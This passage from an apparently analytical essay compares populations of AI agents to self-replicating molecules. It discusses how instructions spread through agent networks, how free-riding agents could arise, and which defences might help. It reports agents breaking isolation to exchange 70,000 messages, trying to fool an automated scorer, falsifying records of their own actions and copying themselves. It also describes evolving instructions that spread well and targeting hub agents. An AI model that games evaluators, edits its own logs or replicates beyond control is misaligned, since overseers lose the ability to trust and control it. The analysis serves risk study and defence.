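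A population does not grow if μ is at least κ, however well its members collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measuring how their abilities change, because a safe result with 16 agents is weak evidence that thousands would be safe.

### Do contacts stay local?

A molecule on a surface reaches only its neighbours, but an AI agent can send a message to any address it knows. Copying a whole model is somewhat more local because models are large. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably attract attention. At one gigabit per second, 500 gigabytes take more than an hour to transfer, while an instruction of a few kilobytes arrives almost at once. Instructions that spread between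 agents are therefore closer to the well-mixed case than agents that copy themselves.

Agents that choose their own partners do not form grids either. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), they formed a network with a few highly connected agents, or hubs.

Hubs make a population easier to take over. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents whose behaviour they had taken from four language models. Pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. Once a population of 10,000 had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always used the other. On the network with the largest hubs, the number needed to give an even chance of overturning the convention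 depended on where those agents were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed | Number among 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The most connected agents | 3% | 300 |
| Random positions | 16% | 1,600 |
| The least connected agents | 35% | 3,500 |

A hub has this influence because it takes part in more interactions. In these simulations, the most connected group of agents had about 12.6 times as many links as the least connected group, and proportionally more interactions.

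For most of the models, committed agents could overturn the old word more easily on any network than in a well-mixed population. This is the opposite of what happened to parasites on a surface, but unlike parasites, the committed agents did not multiply, and the word they promoted was no worse for the group than the old one. The experiment shows how a determined minority can change what others do, which is relevant to spreading instructions, but it does not show that free-riders would outgrow cooperators.

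Sparse networks slowed agreement. With four links per agent, populations based on the model QwQ took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree on a word as well-mixed ones. With 16 links, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Twelve extra links per agent therefore removed most of the effect of distance.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested spread more directly in teams of six coding agents. They instructed one agent to promote an ideology and let it message either all the others or only one. Adoption was much lower when it could message only one, because the instruction usually failed to pass through that agent to the rest. However, the researchers had selected instructions that spread well when the first agent could message everyone. Instructions selected to spread through an intermediate agent might do better, so the result may overstate how much this restriction protects a team.

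The number of links matters less if agents can send only a limited number of messages. Suppose an agent passes a false claim along each link with probability 0.3 before correcting it. With two links, it infects 0.6 others on average and the claim dies out, but with five links it infects 1.5 and the claim spreads. If each agent can send only two messages, the average stays at 0.6 even with five links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) identifies this communication budget as a hidden assumption behind claims that denser networks spread errors.

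The same work describes a drawback of having too few links. Agents can check an answer by taking the majority view of several independent neighbours. If each neighbour is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. A network may need enough links to be reliable but few enough to keep errors from spreading, and in some kinds of network no number of links meets both requirements.

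*Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how agents that evaluate work shift one another's preferences, and found weak effects of about 0.14 to 0.30 between pairs. It concludes that three fully connected agents would nevertheless set off a cascade, because their combined effect, 1.39, exceeds one. This is doubtful evidence of spread, because two neighbours with an effect of at most 0.30 each can contribute only about 0.6. The rest must come from something else, perhaps each agent's tendency to keep its own preference.

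Experiments on cooperation itself provide little evidence that local contact helps. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), language models faced social dilemmas on a clustered network, a network with hubs and a random network. Most models cooperated more on the random network, where contacts are least local, than on the other two. Llama3 was the exception, with cooperation rates of 97% on the clustered and hub networks and 87% on the random network when different models played together. The choice of model mattered more than the network. When all the players in a group were the same model, Mistral always cooperated on every network, while Gemma3 and Phi3 cooperated much less.

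*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found marked differences between models when it placed 625 agents with identical incentives on a grid, each with about four neighbours. These experiments compare how often agents cooperate. RNA replicators on a surface become surrounded by their own copies, but agents that only change their choices in response to their neighbours do not.

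### Do groups start small?

A small new group has a good chance of containing no free-riders. If 1% of the available agents free-ride and members join at random, 95% of teams of five start without any, compared with 37% of teams of 100. Companies can choose the size of their teams, so keeping groups small is easier with AI agents than with molecules. Small groups conflict with Crawley and Tanaka's threshold only if the work requires a large group.

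Many AI teams are not random samples, because all their members are copies of one agent. If that agent cooperates reliably, the team starts with no free-riders, whatever its size. But if the agent has an inherited flaw, every team made from it has the flaw too. The teams then do not differ, so the between-group term of the Price equation is zero and closing the worst teams improves nothing. Variety among the agents creates differences between teams that selection can act on, but it also lets in some free-riders.

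A new group must also leave behind the parasites of the old one. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their instructions survived when an agent's working context was wiped, because infected agents had written them into memory and configuration files. A team that inherits its predecessor's files is like a droplet that carries over parasites from the previous one. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) similarly describes shared memory as a high-risk route for attacks. Once agents share memory, returning a system to an earlier safe state is much harder than with a single agent.

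### Do groups with more cooperators spread faster?

Organisations can expand the teams that do well and close the ones that don't, much as Matsumura's group sorted its droplets. Competition may also change how agents behave within a group. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), combining repeated interaction with competition between groups often raised cooperation, especially in Qwen3 and Phi4. According to the study, much of the outcome depended on the model and how well it understood the game. Because this change in behaviour is a response to incentives and doesn't require replacing groups, it could add to the effect of expanding and closing teams.

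Selection between groups is only as effective as the measure used to judge their success. Suppose that free-riders take over any team they enter, and that a review passes every good team but closes only half of the ruined ones. By the formula for sorted droplets, teams could then average at most about 1.6 founders if cooperators are to keep free-riders out. If the review passed only one ruined team in ten, the limit would rise to about ten. An organisation that renews all its teams regardless of results has no selection between groups, as with the unsorted droplets.

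Unlike droplets, agents can also try to mislead the sorter. Wijk and colleagues report that during the attack on Hugging Face, agents worked on ways to fool an automated scorer and alter the records of their own actions. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. If a team's renewal depends on records that its members can edit, the teams that spread fastest may be those best at deception.

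### Is leakage low?

In August 2026, Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

A message can carry a spreading instruction, a working trick or an offer of help, so it can have the same effect as a migrant without any agent moving. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, each migrant a group sends out in its lifetime adds one to the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs. An agent can send hundreds of messages in an afternoon. Only a fraction of them will convert the recipient, but even at a 1% success rate, 500 messages would have the effect of five migrants.

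Leakage also has benefits, as it did for the loose protocells of Kamimura's group. Teams that exchange solutions avoid repeating one another's work. Software can restrict an exchange to a fixed format, such as a number or a test result, which leaves little room for an instruction. Biological compartments have few ways to admit one molecule and refuse another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle* lists routing rules, network structure and shared memory among the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads.

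### What favours the free-rider?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on anything that competes and varies, and that species that behave selfishly typically have an advantage over those that are altruistic to others. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may therefore last longer than those that don't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfishness by its effects, so an AI that automates a task and leaves many people without work counts as selfish even if it has no ill intent.

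The models of cooperating replicators qualify this argument. They share its premises, but helpers still persist in them under some conditions because selection also acts on groups. The outcome then depends on the population's structure, which competition and variation alone do not determine. But while grouping can favour agents that help one another, it does not protect people outside the group, who are Hendrycks's main concern. To protect them, a group's survival would have to depend on how well it serves people, for example because customers stop paying for a team that harms them.

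Speed also favors free-riders. If copies double every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's upper limit, one copy could become a thousand in about nine hours, before a weekly review of teams had begun.

The most important difference from RNA parasites may be that people can design free-riding agents deliberately. RNA parasites arise by accident and may be weak at first, as most were in Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler's simulation. A designer can make a free-riding agent strong from the start, release it in many groups at once and aim it at the hubs. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their instructions over successive generations and kept the versions that spread best. This let them make improvements by computer that molecules need many rounds of copying to achieve.

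### What favours the cooperators?

Developers can also defend agents deliberately. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost totally immune to their mind viruses. A company can add such a warning to all its agents on the same day, whereas resistance became common among RNA hosts only after the best-defended hosts outgrew the others. In most cases, harmful instructions also spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt an ideology of AI supremacy that spread to several other models. These tests used teams of six, and the instructions had not evolved against the warning, so new versions might still get past it.

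Identity checks could protect agents as recognition protected the replicators in Stringmol. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring the organisation that deploys an agent to register every copy when it is made, and prohibiting any other copying. Contracts could require registered agents to report any unregistered agent they meet, and could make a legally responsible person liable for what an unregistered copy does. Liability changes the incentives of a free-riding agent's owner, whereas molecules have no owners to hold liable. Each owner could also have a single quota for all its copies, so that making another copy would bring no additional computing power.

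This is a legal proposal, and it has not yet been tested against a population of agents that try to evade it. Checks also take time and money. If competitors kept free-riders scarce, a company that skipped registration would gain an advantage, like the simpler replicators that displaced the well-defended ones in Stringmol. An enforced legal duty can prevent this, because a company then cannot save money by dropping the check.

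Shutting down failing groups and unauthorised copies could be very effective. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, with κ = 1, increasing the fraction of agents lost in each attempt from 20% to 25% raises the takeoff threshold from 463 agents to about 2,900. Increasing it to 40% raises the threshold to about 1.7 million. The effect is so large because collaboration improves success only slowly in this example (β = 0.035). If β were 0.35, the threshold at a 40% loss rate would be only about 51 agents.

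Shutting down AI copies requires finding them and having the power to stop them. Gupta reports Anthropic's warning that AI models spreading across household devices would have no central switch. Excluding copies requires less, because a group that checks identity before sharing its tools, data or computing power can refuse an unregistered copy without knowing where it runs. The group cannot, however, stop that copy from taking resources elsewhere.
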